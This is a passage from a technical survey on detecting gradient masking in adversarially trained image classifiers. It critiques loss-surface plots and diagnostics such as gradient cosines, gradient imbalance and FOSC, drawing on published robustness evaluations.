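Both models make the same decision at every point, so they are equally robust, and with ε = 8/255 both have adversarial examples in this direction. The original model's loss rises steadily from the start, by 0.054 per brightness step, while the rescaled model's loss has an initial slope of about 10⁻⁴², too small for PGD to use reliably. Plots up to four steps would show a slope for the original model and a flat surface for the rescaled one, and a reader might conclude that the rescaled model was more robust. A plot up to eight steps would show the sharp rise in the rescaled model's loss, but only if its slice contained this direction.

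If saturation caused a plateau, the slope reappears when the logits are divided by a constant and the loss is plotted again. If preprocessing rounds the pixels to a few levels, the surface stays flat between jumps because the logits don't change there. In a model that is insensitive to small changes, the margin loses only a small share of its starting value. In the example, it loses 80% within four steps, regardless of scale.

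### Smooth surfaces around missed examples

Before taking a smooth plot as support for a high robust accuracy, a reader has to grant four assumptions:

- The slice contains a direction that leads towards an adversarial example, if one exists.
- The inputs in the plots are typical of the test set.
- The axes cover the range up to ε, and the vertical scale allows a comparison with other models.
- An attack that follows gradients will succeed on a smooth surface if there is anything to find.

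A test-set result can support the assumption about typical inputs. Eustratiadis and colleagues backed up their single-image plots by measuring the accuracy lost across the test set. Even in well-labelled plots, the same axis unit can represent different amounts of change. In the plots of Teymourian and colleagues, one unit on each axis is one FGSM step, which is 8/255 for two datasets and 3/255 for TissueMNIST. The TissueMNIST surfaces can therefore be compared with the others in fractions of ε, but not in brightness steps.

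*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* shows four images with smooth surfaces on which PGD failed but another attack, MultiTargeted, succeeded, contrary to the assumption that smooth surfaces are easy to attack. MultiTargeted searches separately for an adversarial example in each wrong class. It lowered the model's robust accuracy to 56.30%, compared with 61.10% for PGD. More random restarts would probably not have closed this gap, since PGD did slightly worse with 1,000 restarts of 100 steps than with 20 restarts of 200 steps.

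A smooth loss can still have several hills, and this may be what happened. Suppose that at the input, class A's logit is 2 below the correct class's and class B's is 3 below. Within ε, a perturbation can close A's gap by at most 1.5 logits, but it can close B's by 3.5. An attack that pushes whichever wrong class is closest will push A and end half a logit short, while an attack aimed at B succeeds. This can happen without spikes or a plateau, and a slice through A's hill may not contain B's.

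Neither axis of the slices in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* was chosen to lead to the example that MultiTargeted had found, so the slices could miss it. Other checks also failed to reveal gradient masking. The model kept 64.9% accuracy under a gradient-free attack, more than under PGD, and on randomly selected images PGD reached nearly the same loss from every random start. The researchers found images where the final loss varied between starts only when they looked at those on which the attacks disagreed. They took this variation as evidence of masking.

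The smooth surfaces were only partly misleading, since the gap was under five points and many masked defences have lost far more. But a model can have a smooth surface without being robust. Eustratiadis and colleagues show one for an undefended ResNet-18, a kind of network that PGD normally defeats on almost every image at this ε. A smooth surface is useful mainly because it makes one explanation for a failed gradient attack less likely.

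### Why random directions reveal little

The assumption about the slice is hardest to defend when both axes are random. In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied why models that withstand large random changes misclassify inputs after much smaller adversarial ones. They proved that for an input close to a locally linear decision boundary, the probability that a random perturbation crosses the boundary shrinks exponentially with the number of dimensions.

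The reason is that only the part of a perturbation that points at the boundary helps to cross it. Let the boundary be a flat surface at a Euclidean distance r, and draw perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R in n dimensions. The share that crosses is at most

½ · (1 − r²/R²)^(n/2)

With R = 5r, the formula gives at most 49% in one dimension, but about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image.

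Real boundaries are less extreme, though random search still does badly. Sutton and colleagues trained a separate network on each of several two-class problems and ran a gradient attack on every image. For each image where the attack succeeded, they tried 2,000 random perturbations drawn from a ball several times as large as the smallest adversarial perturbation they had found.

| Test images | Gradient attack succeeds | Random succeeds, ball 5 times as large | Random succeeds, ball 10 times as large |
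|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 53.01% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not measured | 2.5% |
| ImageNet, VGG19 | 97.07% | not measured | 1.4% |

The random columns give shares of the images that the gradient attack could change. The CIFAR-10 figures are far higher than the formula for a flat boundary predicts, presumably because real boundaries curve and the attack does not always find the nearest error. ImageNet images have about 49 times as many dimensions as CIFAR-10 images, and random perturbations succeeded much less often on them. The networks also differ, so dimension may not explain the whole gap. But on all four networks, an evaluator relying on random perturbations would have judged many vulnerable images safe.

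A plot along two random directions shows slightly more than a plot along one, because the reader can look along any line in the plane. But if a flat boundary is at distance r from an n-dimensional input, a random plane through the input still typically meets it at about r·√(n/2). That is 39r for a CIFAR-10 image and 274r for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Changes that large may leave the valid pixel range as well as the threat model. The plotted surface within ε will then look flat or gently sloped whether or not an adversarial example is close by.

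### The case of DRIFT

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this type of plot to argue that their defence, DRIFT, does not mask gradients. DRIFT places four small trained filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and picks one at random each time the model runs. Training pushes the gradients through different filters to point in different directions, so that a perturbation made for one filter is less likely to work on another.

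The plot covers a 41 × 41 grid along two random orthonormal directions, with coefficients from −3/255 to 3/255. Each point is the average loss over the same 128 random draws. The surface is smooth and nearly planar, and the loss varies by only about 0.00004 to 0.00005. Guesmi and Shafique interpret this surface as a sign of informative, well-behaved gradients.

The scale makes this reading hard to support. Orthonormal directions have length one, so each coefficient is a Euclidean distance spread over all the pixels. For a 224 × 224 colour image, which has 150,528 values, a coefficient of 3/255 moves a typical pixel by less than a hundredth of a brightness step, about one five-hundredth of the ε = 4/255 used in the attacks. Almost any differentiable network would look planar over such a short distance. Fixing the draws also removes the roughness that changing filters would cause.

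Guesmi and Shafique report a median gradient length of 1.67 on one of their models, a vision transformer. To a first approximation, a full step along the sign of a gradient of that length could raise the loss by up to 10, depending on how evenly the gradient is spread over the pixels. The approximation would become inaccurate well before a full step, but the plot's loss range of 0.00005 is still about 200,000 times smaller than that estimate. The plot therefore doesn't show what happens over the distance that an attacker can use.

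They also ran a finite-difference check, which tests whether the computed gradient matches the actual change in loss. For a random direction v of length one and a small step η, it compares

v · ∇ₓL  with  [L(x + ηv) − L(x − ηv)] / 2η

With ten directions per image and three values of η, the median difference was between 0.005 and 0.008. Guesmi and Shafique took these small differences as evidence that the gradients were not masked. But the slope along a random direction is also small, typically 1.67/√150,528 ≈ 0.004 for a gradient of length 1.67 in 150,528 dimensions. The differences are therefore as large as the slopes being checked, and a computed gradient of all zeros would have given about the same result.

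The gradient computation may explain some of the mismatch. It used a stand-in derivative that treats each filter as if it left the image unchanged, even though the filters are differentiable. A more informative check would use the exact derivative and set v to the gradient's own direction. The slope in that direction should be 1.67, so a difference of 0.006 would be an error of less than half a percent.

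Even a perfect match would show only that the gradient is correct near the input. In the one-variable example at the start, a finite-difference check would confirm that the gradient at δ = 0 is 0.2, but following that gradient leads away from the adversarial examples.

The paper's attack results are more revealing than either diagnostic. Its main adaptive attacks average the gradient over five random draws per step. In a separate test on the vision transformer, Guesmi and Shafique increased the number of draws:

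| ε | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At ε = 4/255, the accuracy measured with five draws was at least 19 points too high, and accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. A smooth plot averaged over 128 draws could not have revealed this, because the attack it was meant to support used only five. An attacker who knows the four filters doesn't need to sample them. Averaging one gradient from each gives the exact mean and takes less computation than five random draws, but none of the tables in *DRIFT* includes this attack. ICLR 2026 lists the paper as a poster, and no independent team appears to have published a re-evaluation.

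## Measuring whether gradients point towards adversarial examples

A plot shows where the gradient leads for only a few images, so researchers have proposed measures that cover a whole test set. Some compare the gradient's direction at different points, and others test how far from the input the gradient still predicts the model's behaviour. Most use little more than the gradients that a PGD run already computes.

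### Comparing directions

If FGSM and PGD produce similar perturbations, δ_F and δ_P, the gradient at the original image was a good guide to where PGD ended up. Cosine similarity measures this:

cos(δ_F, δ_P) = (δ_F · δ_P) / (‖δ_F‖₂ · ‖δ_P‖₂)

A cosine of 1 means the two directions are the same, and 0 means they are unrelated. If both attacks move every pixel value by the full ε, the cosine equals 2p − 1, where p is the share of pixel values they move the same way. A cosine of 0.72 then means they move 86% of the values the same way, and 0.07 means about 53%. Two random sign vectors the size of a CIFAR-10 image typically have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero.

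A second measure follows PGD along its path and averages the cosine between consecutive steps s₁, …, s_T:

A = (1/(T − 1)) · Σₜ cos(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

Gomes calls this PGD collinearity and defines it with the perturbation "returned at" each iteration, which could mean either that iteration's step or the total perturbation so far. The published values go down to 0.04, so they must be for individual steps. Totals from neighbouring iterations overlap so much that their cosine would be at least 0.71 before any projection, even if every step were at right angles to all the others.

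Step-wise gradient cosine similarity, SGCS, compares every step with every other step. It comes from Lee, Bae and Yoon (2021), in *Gradient Masking of Label Smoothing in Adversarial Robustness*. For a k-step attack with gradients g₀, …, g_{k−1},

SGCS = (1/(k(k − 1))) · Σ_{i≠j} cos(sign gᵢ, sign gⱼ)

averaged over the test images. Lee and colleagues reported in 2021 that some false defences performed up to 32% worse under their evaluation than under earlier ones. Li and colleagues, who later used SGCS together with FOSC to study TRADES, take a smaller value as a sign of more gradient masking.

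The two path measures can give different results. Suppose the gradient turns by 10° at each step of a ten-step attack. Consecutive gradients have a cosine of 0.98, but the average over all 45 pairs is 0.75, because the angle grows to 90° between the first and last gradients. If the gradient instead flips between two opposite directions, consecutive gradients have a cosine of −1 and the average over all pairs is −0.11. An evaluator who looked only at the average over all pairs might conclude that the gradients were random. The cosine between consecutive gradients shows that the attack is stepping back and forth across a ridge, and shorter steps may fix that.

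### Size and linearity

The average length of the input gradient, E‖∇ₓL‖₂, is the easiest measure to compute but one of the hardest to interpret. Gomes expected masked networks to have long gradients because their loss rises sharply near the input. The 2022 results match this expectation for catastrophic overfitting, where the average length was 0.40, compared with 0.02 after PGD training. But when saturated outputs cause the masking, the gradients are short.

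Gradient length can also vary within a single model. An undefended ResNet-18, trained for 20 epochs, had an average gradient length of 0.25 on test images and 0.0001 on training images, all of which it classified correctly, presumably with great confidence. Its FGSM–PGD cosine was 0.29 on both sets, since a cosine ignores length. But if gradients become short enough, rounding can change their direction too. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (2025) identifies floating-point underflow and rounding as key causes of wrong attack gradients, and rescales the loss to reduce them. When gradients are very short, it makes sense to recompute any cosine at higher numerical precision before interpreting it.

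Linearity measures test how well the gradient predicts what happens after a full-size step. Gomes uses the logit z of the predicted class and its linear approximation ẑ(x + δ) = z(x) + δ · ∇z(x):

linearisation error = |ẑ(x + δ) − z(x + δ)| / |z(x + δ)|

Because the actual logit is in the denominator, a few images with a logit near zero can dominate the average. This may be why the overfitted network's error was 3.4 at ε = 8/255 but 148.5 at 16/255. Reporting the median as well would show whether a few images were responsible. *Slope* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) compares the expected and actual increases in the loss after one attack step. For a full FGSM step, the expected increase is ε · Σ|gᵢ|, so a much smaller actual increase means that the step overshot or the loss surface flattened out.

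Both of those measures test one perturbation at a time. The local linearity measure that Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) define in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* looks for the worst error anywhere in the allowed region:

γ(x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of |L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇ₓL(x)|

It follows that, for every allowed δ,

L(x + δ) ≤ L(x) + ε · Σ|gᵢ| + γ(x)

If the right-hand side is below 0.693, the correct class keeps more than half of the probability everywhere in the region, so no adversarial example exists. In the one-variable example at the start, FGSM and PGD move in the same direction, which gives a cosine of 1, and both fail. But γ is 1.1 and the bound is 1.4, which is above 0.693, so the measure doesn't rule out the adversarial examples that the cosine misses.

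γ is itself a maximum, so a gradient-based search only gives a lower bound on it, and the guarantee is lost. A large estimate proves that the loss is non-linear, but a small one may only mean that the search failed, just as an attack can fail.

### How the measures compare on 25 models

Gomes computed several of these measures in 2022 for 25 CIFAR-10 models with ResNet-18 and WideResNet-28 architectures. Eleven came from published defences, and the rest had simple defences or none. The reported accuracies are multiples of half a percentage point, which suggests they were measured on about 200 test images, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

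To decide which models masked their gradients, Gomes used warning signs from Athalye and colleagues and added another, a large gap between a model's accuracy under single-step attacks and its accuracy under stronger ones. The attacks included SPSA, which estimates the slope of the loss from the model's outputs at randomly shifted inputs, without using the model's gradients.

The table shows eight of the models. PGD and AutoAttack figures are robust accuracies at ε = 8/255.

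| Model | PGD | AutoAttack | FGSM–PGD cosine | Consecutive-step cosine | Linearisation error | Boundary alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended ResNet-18, 100 epochs | 0% | 0% | 0.06 | 0.04 | 3.85 | 0.34 |
| PGD training | 29.5% | 27.5% | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.85 |
| FGSM training, catastrophic overfitting | 0% | 0% | 0.07 | 0.06 | 3.37 | 0.56 |
| Gradient clipping | 11.5% | 0% | 0.12 | 0.06 | 4.63 | 0.14 |
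| Training with extra unlabelled data | 59.0% | 57.0% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| Geometry-aware training | 66.5% | 58.5% | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.13 | 0.66 |
| Feature Scatter | 67.5% | 39.0% | 0.48 | 0.31 | 2.01 | 0.21 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 73.5% | 39.0% | 0.45 | 0.30 | 2.97 | 0.16 |

Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter are both variants of adversarial training that change how the training perturbations are made. Adversarial Interpolation kept 73.5% accuracy under PGD, a white-box attack, and 73.0% under SPSA, a gradient-free one, but only 39.0% under AutoAttack. For Feature Scatter, the three figures were 67.5%, 67.0% and 39.0%. Comparing PGD with SPSA therefore gave almost no reason to suspect either defence. The FGSM–PGD cosine did separate the two from the other nine published defences, which scored between 0.65 and 0.77. It takes about ten gradients per image, far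 less computation than AutoAttack.

An evaluator who worked through the whole checklist would have found reasons to doubt both defences without computing a cosine. Adversarial Interpolation kept 4% accuracy under PGD with no limit on the size of the change, when its accuracy should have fallen to zero. Doubling ε to 16/255 lowered PGD accuracy by only 3.5 points for Adversarial Interpolation and 6 for Feature Scatter, compared with 26 to 34 points for the other nine.

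Gomes ranked the measures by how well they correlated with two accuracy gaps, FGSM minus PGD and FGSM minus AutoAttack. The FGSM–PGD cosine and the consecutive-step cosine correlated best. This test favours them, since a network on which FGSM and PGD point in different directions will often have different accuracies under the two attacks. The test is also about whether to trust an FGSM score, which few evaluators need to know today. After catastrophic overfitting the cosine is only 0.07, but accuracy is 0% under both PGD and AutoAttack, so the PGD score needs no correction.

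The last column of the table may be more useful for checking whether a PGD score is too high. It uses DeepFool, an attack that looks for the nearest point x′ to an image x across the decision boundary, where the model predicts a new class. Let f(v) be the input gradient at v of the new class's logit minus the original class's logit. The column reports the cosine between f(x) and f(x′), which shows whether the direction towards the new class at the image resembles the direction at the boundary.

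Gomes judged this measure the worst of all. But its three lowest values among the 25 models belong to gradient clipping, Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, the only models on which PGD accuracy was more than ten points above AutoAttack accuracy. This is weak evidence, because the pattern involves only three models and was found after the fact, but there is a plausible reason for it. The FGSM–PGD cosine uses PGD's end point as the reference even when PGD has failed, while DeepFool's end point is meant to lie on the boundary. Nobody appears to have tested whether the pattern holds for a new set of defences.

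### Values that mislead

A low cosine means that the gradient changes a lot within the allowed region, which can happen without masking. The undefended ResNet-18 in the table scored 0.06, slightly lower than the overfitted network, yet PGD defeated it on every image. Adversarial examples may be so common around an undefended image that PGD can find one in a very different direction from FGSM's. Training time also affects the cosine, since the same architecture scored 0.29 after 20 epochs. A defended model trained with a penalty on the sensitivity of its outputs (Jacobian regularisation) scored 0.58, below all nine normal published defences, but its PGD accuracy was only half a point above its AutoAttack accuracy.

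High values can also be misleading, because PGD can still moderately overestimate the robustness of a model with a normal cosine. Geometry-aware training, which weights training images by how easily an attack reaches the decision boundary, and training with extra unlabelled data both had a cosine of about 0.68, identical to four decimal places. Yet the gap between accuracy under PGD and under AutoAttack was 8 points for geometry-aware training (16 images, if the test set had 200) and 2 points for training with extra data.

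Gomes also warns that the values depend on the architecture, so each architecture needs a robust reference model. They also depend on ε. The PGD-trained network's cosine fell from 0.72 to 0.58 when the test ε rose from 8/255 to 16/255, and a network trained at 16/255 scored 0.79 at a test ε of 8/255. The safest comparison uses a PGD-trained model with the same architecture and training ε, and runs the same attack on the same images. Recording the whole distribution over images also helps, because the average can hide gradient masking that affects only a few of them. If one image in ten is affected and scores 0.1 while the others score 0.7, the average is still 0.64.

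### Imbalanced gradients

A gradient can be accurate and stable and still lead away from an adversarial example because two parts of the loss pull in different directions. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Imbalanced Gradients*, study this with the margin loss

L = z_max − z_y

where z_y is the logit of the correct class and z_max is the highest logit of any other class. An attack can raise this loss by raising z_max or by lowering z_y. The gradients are imbalanced when one term dominates and takes the attack in a worse direction than the other term would.

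Their toy example has one input value, x = 0, which an attacker can change by up to 2 in either direction. The correct class's logit falls quickly as x increases, and the wrong class's logit rises slowly as x decreases. The first effect is stronger at x = 0, so the attack moves right and stops at x = 2, where the model is still correct, missing an adversarial example to the left. FGSM and PGD would agree perfectly here, as they do in the one-variable example at the start.

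Ma and colleagues measure the problem with the gradient imbalance ratio, GIR:

1. For each pixel value, compute the gradients of z_max and of −z_y separately.
2. Keep only the pixel values where the two gradients have opposite signs.
3. Add up the size of the net gradient over the values where z_max dominates (r₁), and again over the values where −z_y dominates (r₂).
4. Take the larger of r₁/r₂ and r₂/r₁.

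For example, suppose the gradients with respect to three pixel values are (0.3, −0.2, 0.1) for z_max and (−0.1, 0.9, 0.4) for −z_y. The third pair has the same sign, so it is excluded. The first pair leaves a net gradient of 0.2 in favour of z_max, and the second leaves 0.7 in favour of −z_y, so GIR is 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. The ratio doesn't show which term dominates, so an evaluator should also record r₁ and r₂.

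On 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, some of the defences had a much higher GIR than an undefended network or one with standard adversarial training. Ma and colleagues then ran PGD-20 on each term of the margin loss separately. Against standard adversarial training, attacking a single term was less effective than attacking the full loss, as expected. Against four other defences, including Feature Scatter and Adversarial Interpolation, raising z_max alone worked better than attacking the full loss. For one image in the Adversarial Interpolation model, the margin loss was flat in the direction that lowers the correct class's logit, z_y, and rose steeply in the opposite direction, so an attack on that image could succeed by raising z_y.

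This may also explain why SPSA did no better than PGD on these two defences. SPSA doesn't use the computed gradient, but it still estimates the slope of a loss. If the slope around the image doesn't point towards adversarial examples, an accurate estimate of it won't either.

Attacking each term separately is a useful check by itself and takes only two more PGD runs. If either run finds adversarial examples that the full loss missed, the original robust accuracy was too high. GIR is less direct. Ma and colleagues note that it can reveal an imbalance but cannot predict how much robustness has been overestimated. Their Margin Decomposition attack, built on the same idea, attacks one term for its first steps and then switches to the full margin loss, alternating between restarts which term it attacks first. It lowered robust accuracy by more than 2 points beyond the best single attack used before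 on six of 17 defences published since 2018.

They name label smoothing as one of the main causes. This technique trains the model to give the correct class, say, 90% probability instead of 100%, with the rest spread over the other classes. Other studies have linked label smoothing to attacks that fail too easily. *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness* (2020) concludes that it stops most gradient-based attacks without making a model reliably robust, and that attacks can get past it with larger steps, restarts and different starting points. In *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022), the researchers deliberately produced a masked model by combining FGSM training with label smoothing and a larger random starting perturbation. There is therefore good reason to attack the two terms separately when a defence uses label smoothing, even if the FGSM–PGD cosine looks normal.

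### Classifiers trained by reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (Zou, Singelée and colleagues, 2026) applies similar measures to classifiers trained with reinforcement learning. During training, the network picks a label at random, partly according to its own output probabilities, and receives a reward if the label is correct. The researchers compared a six-layer network trained this way on CIFAR-10 with a network of the same architecture trained in the usual way.

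They tracked the cosine between raw gradients at consecutive attack steps. It stayed at about 0.8 for the ordinary network and fell to about −0.2 for the reinforcement-learning one. They also measured how much the gradient's direction varies around an image. With g(x + η) as the gradient at a copy of the image with Gaussian noise η, and ū as the average direction over many such copies,

D = E[1 − cos(g(x + η), ū)]

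D is zero when the gradients at all the noisy copies point the same way. It was clearly higher for the reinforcement-learning network than for the ordinary network. Under a PGD attack limited to a Euclidean distance of 7, the reinforcement-learning network was 55.77% accurate and the ordinary network was 5.00% accurate.

Most of this difference came from the attack used. Under the full AutoAttack ensemble, accuracy was 11.96% for the reinforcement-learning network and 11.6% for the ordinary one. Adversarial examples computed on the ordinary network reduced the reinforcement-learning network's accuracy to 8.29%, compared with 55.77% under a direct attack. Zou and colleagues accept that the adversarial examples still exist and that their training method mainly makes them harder to find.

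Their results also allow a stricter test. Changing all 3,072 values of an image by 16/255 moves it a Euclidean distance of 3.48, so every adversarial example within ε = 16/255 in the ℓ∞ norm also lies within a Euclidean distance of 3.5. The table compares PGD under these two limits.

| Attack | Ordinary training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, Euclidean distance up to 3.5 | 14.26% | 65.52% |
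| PGD, ℓ∞ norm up to 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% |

The first attack was allowed larger perturbations than the second but succeeded far less often. If both results come from the same network, that network's true robust accuracy at a Euclidean distance of 3.5 is at most 4.18%, so the reported 65.52% is at least 61 percentage points too high.

The second attack also uses the network's gradients, but only their signs. So the gradients did lead to adversarial examples, but the Euclidean version of PGD failed to follow them. Zou and colleagues attribute the difference to the sign operation, which discards the sizes of the gradient's entries. One would also expect a negative cosine if the steps were too long for the surface, which a run with shorter steps could test. Either way, the cosine between consecutive steps depends on both the attack and the model. For example, the ordinary network's cosine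 was 0.8, but Gomes measured 0.04 for an undefended ResNet-18 with a different version of PGD, so no single threshold could suit both.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training still gave higher accuracy than adversarial training alone under the full set of AutoAttack attacks (32.41% versus 19.55%). Both networks were trained on FGSM examples at ε = 3/255, which is a weak form of adversarial training, so it is unclear whether the combination would also outperform a stronger form.

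### Which pixels should count

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, object to computing cosine similarity over the full gradient because it treats every pixel as an active contributor, although a robust classifier's gradient is close to zero at many pixels. Their point is about comparing the gradients of two different models, but it also matters for comparisons within one model.

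Near-zero gradient entries matter most for measures that use signs, such as SGCS. They add very little to a raw-gradient cosine, but in SGCS an entry of 0.0000001 counts as much as an entry of 0.1. Suppose that 20% of the pixel values have a strong gradient whose sign never changes during an attack, while the other 80% have tiny gradients with random signs. SGCS will be about 0.2, which looks like masking, even though the attack is moving in a consistent direction at every pixel that affects the loss.

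The alternative that Wang and colleagues propose is an adversarial sensitivity map, which gives each pixel value one of three labels:

mᵢ = 0 if |gᵢ| ≤ τ, and mᵢ = sign(gᵢ) otherwise

Wang and colleagues set the threshold τ to 10⁻⁵ and take the cosine between two maps. An evaluator could apply the same idea to the steps of one attack by computing SGCS once over all pixel values and once over only those above the threshold. If only the first figure is low, insensitive pixels are probably the reason. Wang and colleagues used their maps to study whether adversarial examples for one defence also work on another, so there is no evidence yet on how well this version would detect masking.

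A fixed threshold works poorly when a model is very confident, because the model's gradients shrink. The undefended ResNet-18 with an average gradient length of 0.0001 on its training images would have typical entries of about 0.000002, so the map would label nearly every pixel as insensitive. Keeping the same share of the largest entries in each image, such as the top 20%, avoids this problem.

Some defences have no usable gradient to compare. For defences that clean an image before classifying it, Wang and colleagues build the map from the cleaned image instead. They make five copies of the image with random noise of ±16/255, run the cleaning step ten times on each, and average the results. A location counts as sensitive if its cleaned value changes by more than 2/255 in a way that still depends on the noise. This map shows which parts of the image an attacker can still influence, but not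 which change would cause a misclassification.

To measure whether gradients point towards adversarial examples, an evaluator needs actual adversarial examples, which can be computed against a related defence. Wang and colleagues computed examples through one simplified diffusion-based cleaning step, then tested them on other cleaning methods applied before the same classifier. At ε = 4/255, the attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, without using any gradients from the defences it was tested on.

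## Measuring whether an attack has converged

Cosines between gradients show whether an attack moved in a steady direction, but not whether it had converged when its steps ran out. PGD-10 stops after ten steps even if an eleventh would have raised the loss further. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which estimates how much higher the loss could get elsewhere in the allowed region than at the attack's end point.

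### The definition and its closed form

Let x be the original image, x_k the point where the attack stopped, and g the input gradient at x_k. To a linear approximation, moving from x_k to another point x′ changes the loss by ⟨x′ − x_k, g⟩, which multiplies each pixel's move by its gradient entry and adds up the results. FOSC is the largest such change within the region:

c(x_k) = max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of ⟨x′ − x_k, g⟩

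It can't be negative, because staying at x_k is allowed and gives zero. To get rid of the maximum, split the move into a step back to x and a step from x to x′:

⟨x′ − x_k, g⟩ = ⟨x′ − x, g⟩ − ⟨x_k − x, g⟩

Only the first term depends on x′. As in FGSM, it is largest when every pixel value moves by the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, and it then equals ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries, ‖g‖₁. So

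c(x_k) = ε‖g‖₁ − ⟨x_k − x, g⟩

For three pixel values with ε = 0.03, suppose the gradient at the end point is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and the perturbation is (0.03, −0.03, −0.01). The first term is 0.03 × 0.8 = 0.024 and the second is 0.015 + 0.006 − 0.001 = 0.020, so FOSC is 0.004. If the perturbation of the last pixel value changes to 0.03 and the gradient stays the same, the second term also becomes 0.024 and FOSC drops to 0.

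Writing the perturbation as δ = x_k − x and rearranging shows which pixels are responsible:

c(x_k) = Σ |gᵢ| · (ε − δᵢ · sign gᵢ)

The bracketed term is how far a pixel value can still move in the direction that raises the loss. In the example, the first two values can't move any further and the third can move 0.04, which gives 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.004.

The length of the gradient alone is a poor test of convergence, because an attack often converges at the edge of the allowed region, where the gradient is still long but points out of the region. Wang and colleagues therefore adapted the Frank–Wolfe gap, a standard measure for optimisation under constraints.

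For a concave loss, one that curves downwards everywhere, the linear approximation never lies below the true loss. FOSC would then be an upper bound on the loss that the attack missed. For a real network, the bound needs a second term:

missed loss ≤ FOSC + largest error of the linear approximation made at x_k

The second term is as hard to compute as γ, the local linearity measure from the previous section. Wang and colleagues prove that training converges when the attack's FOSC is small, but their proof assumes that the loss is strongly concave within ε of each training image. The one-variable example from the start doesn't satisfy this assumption, since its loss curves upwards wherever δ is below 0.28.

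### What FOSC showed about adversarial training

In 2019, Wang and colleagues tested how well the attack used in adversarial training works. They trained an eight-layer CIFAR-10 network on PGD-10 examples at ε = 8/255, attacked the test images in the same way, and sorted the results into 20 groups by FOSC, from 0 to 0.1. Groups with FOSC closer to zero had lower accuracy and higher average loss, in a roughly linear relationship.

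They also tracked FOSC and the loss on 20 random images over the steps of the attack. FOSC fell towards zero on all of them, while the loss levelled off at very different values. A loss curve can also show that an attack stopped too early, but FOSC is convenient because its target is the same for every image.

FOSC also revealed differences between training settings that the loss did not. With 20 PGD steps per training example, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and the FOSC values of their training examples clustered most tightly around zero. The loss values had almost the same distribution for every step size.

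Early in training, PGD converged more easily than it did later. Wang and colleagues suspected that such strong examples were harmful at that stage, so they used FGSM for the first 20 of 120 epochs, and the final network was more robust. They then developed this into a schedule. The FOSC threshold starts at 0.5 and falls linearly to zero by epoch 100, and PGD stops working on an image once its FOSC is below the threshold. (Anyone implementing this should follow the paper's text, because the comparison in its printed pseudocode is the wrong way round.)

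The table compares the schedule with standard adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The margin attack runs 30 steps of PGD on the difference between logits instead of on cross-entropy.

| Network | Attack | Standard training | FOSC schedule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight layers | PGD-20 | 40.02% | 42.40% |
| Eight layers | Margin attack | 36.33% | 37.26% |
| WideResNet | PGD-20 | 45.8% | 48.70% |
| WideResNet | Margin attack | 46.8% | 47.27% |

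On the larger network, the gain shrinks from 2.9 points under PGD-20 to 0.5 points under the margin attack, which is about the sampling error of a single accuracy measured on 10,000 test images. Some of the improvement may therefore be specific to attacks on cross-entropy. *DAC-LoRA* (2025) builds on this schedule, using a falling FOSC threshold to set attack strength while adapting a pre-trained model from a few examples.

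These results are only indirect evidence for an evaluator, who needs to know how FOSC behaves on networks whose gradients work poorly. Wang and colleagues studied it on adversarially trained networks whose gradients worked reasonably well.

### Zero because the gradient vanished

If g = 0, both terms of the closed form are zero, and FOSC gives a perfect score whatever the attack has done. This can happen in undefended networks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (Mahmood, Verma and colleagues, 2025) studied two-class classifiers that decide from a 40 × 50 pixel image whether a voter has filled in a bubble on a ballot.

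They ran 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031 on 500 filled and 500 empty bubbles and checked whether every entry of the gradient was exactly zero. For a ResNet-20 trained only on clear marks, the gradient was all zeros at the first step for all 1,000 images. For a small convolutional network, it was all zeros for all 500 filled bubbles and none of the empty ones. A linear support vector machine had no zero gradients on these images.

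Mahmood and colleagues traced the zeros to rounding in computer arithmetic. For one image, the ResNet's logits were 49.218 and −48.582, which makes the wrong class's probability about 3 × 10⁻⁴³. The smallest number that 32-bit arithmetic stores at full precision is about 10⁻³⁸, so the computer rounded the probability to zero and the correct class's probability to one. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the logits is the predicted probabilities minus the true ones, here (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). Every gradient further back in the network is a multiple of this gradient, so it is zero too. A similar-looking image had logits of 18.516 and −18.059, which makes the wrong class's probability about 10⁻¹⁶. The computer could store this probability, so the gradient was not zero.

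When PGD starts from such an image, it never moves. Mahmood and colleagues did not compute FOSC, but the formula gives zero here, as it does for an attack that has found the highest loss in the region.

The table shows how much this can inflate robust accuracy. It compares two losses for APGD, the PGD variant in AutoAttack: cross-entropy and the plain difference between the two logits, used because the usual DLR loss needs at least three classes. The table includes ResNet-20 trained on two different training sets, one of which contains borderline marks.

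| Allowed change per pixel | Clear marks, cross-entropy | Clear marks, logit difference | Borderline marks included, cross-entropy | Borderline marks included, logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 100% | 100% | 16.8% | 0% |
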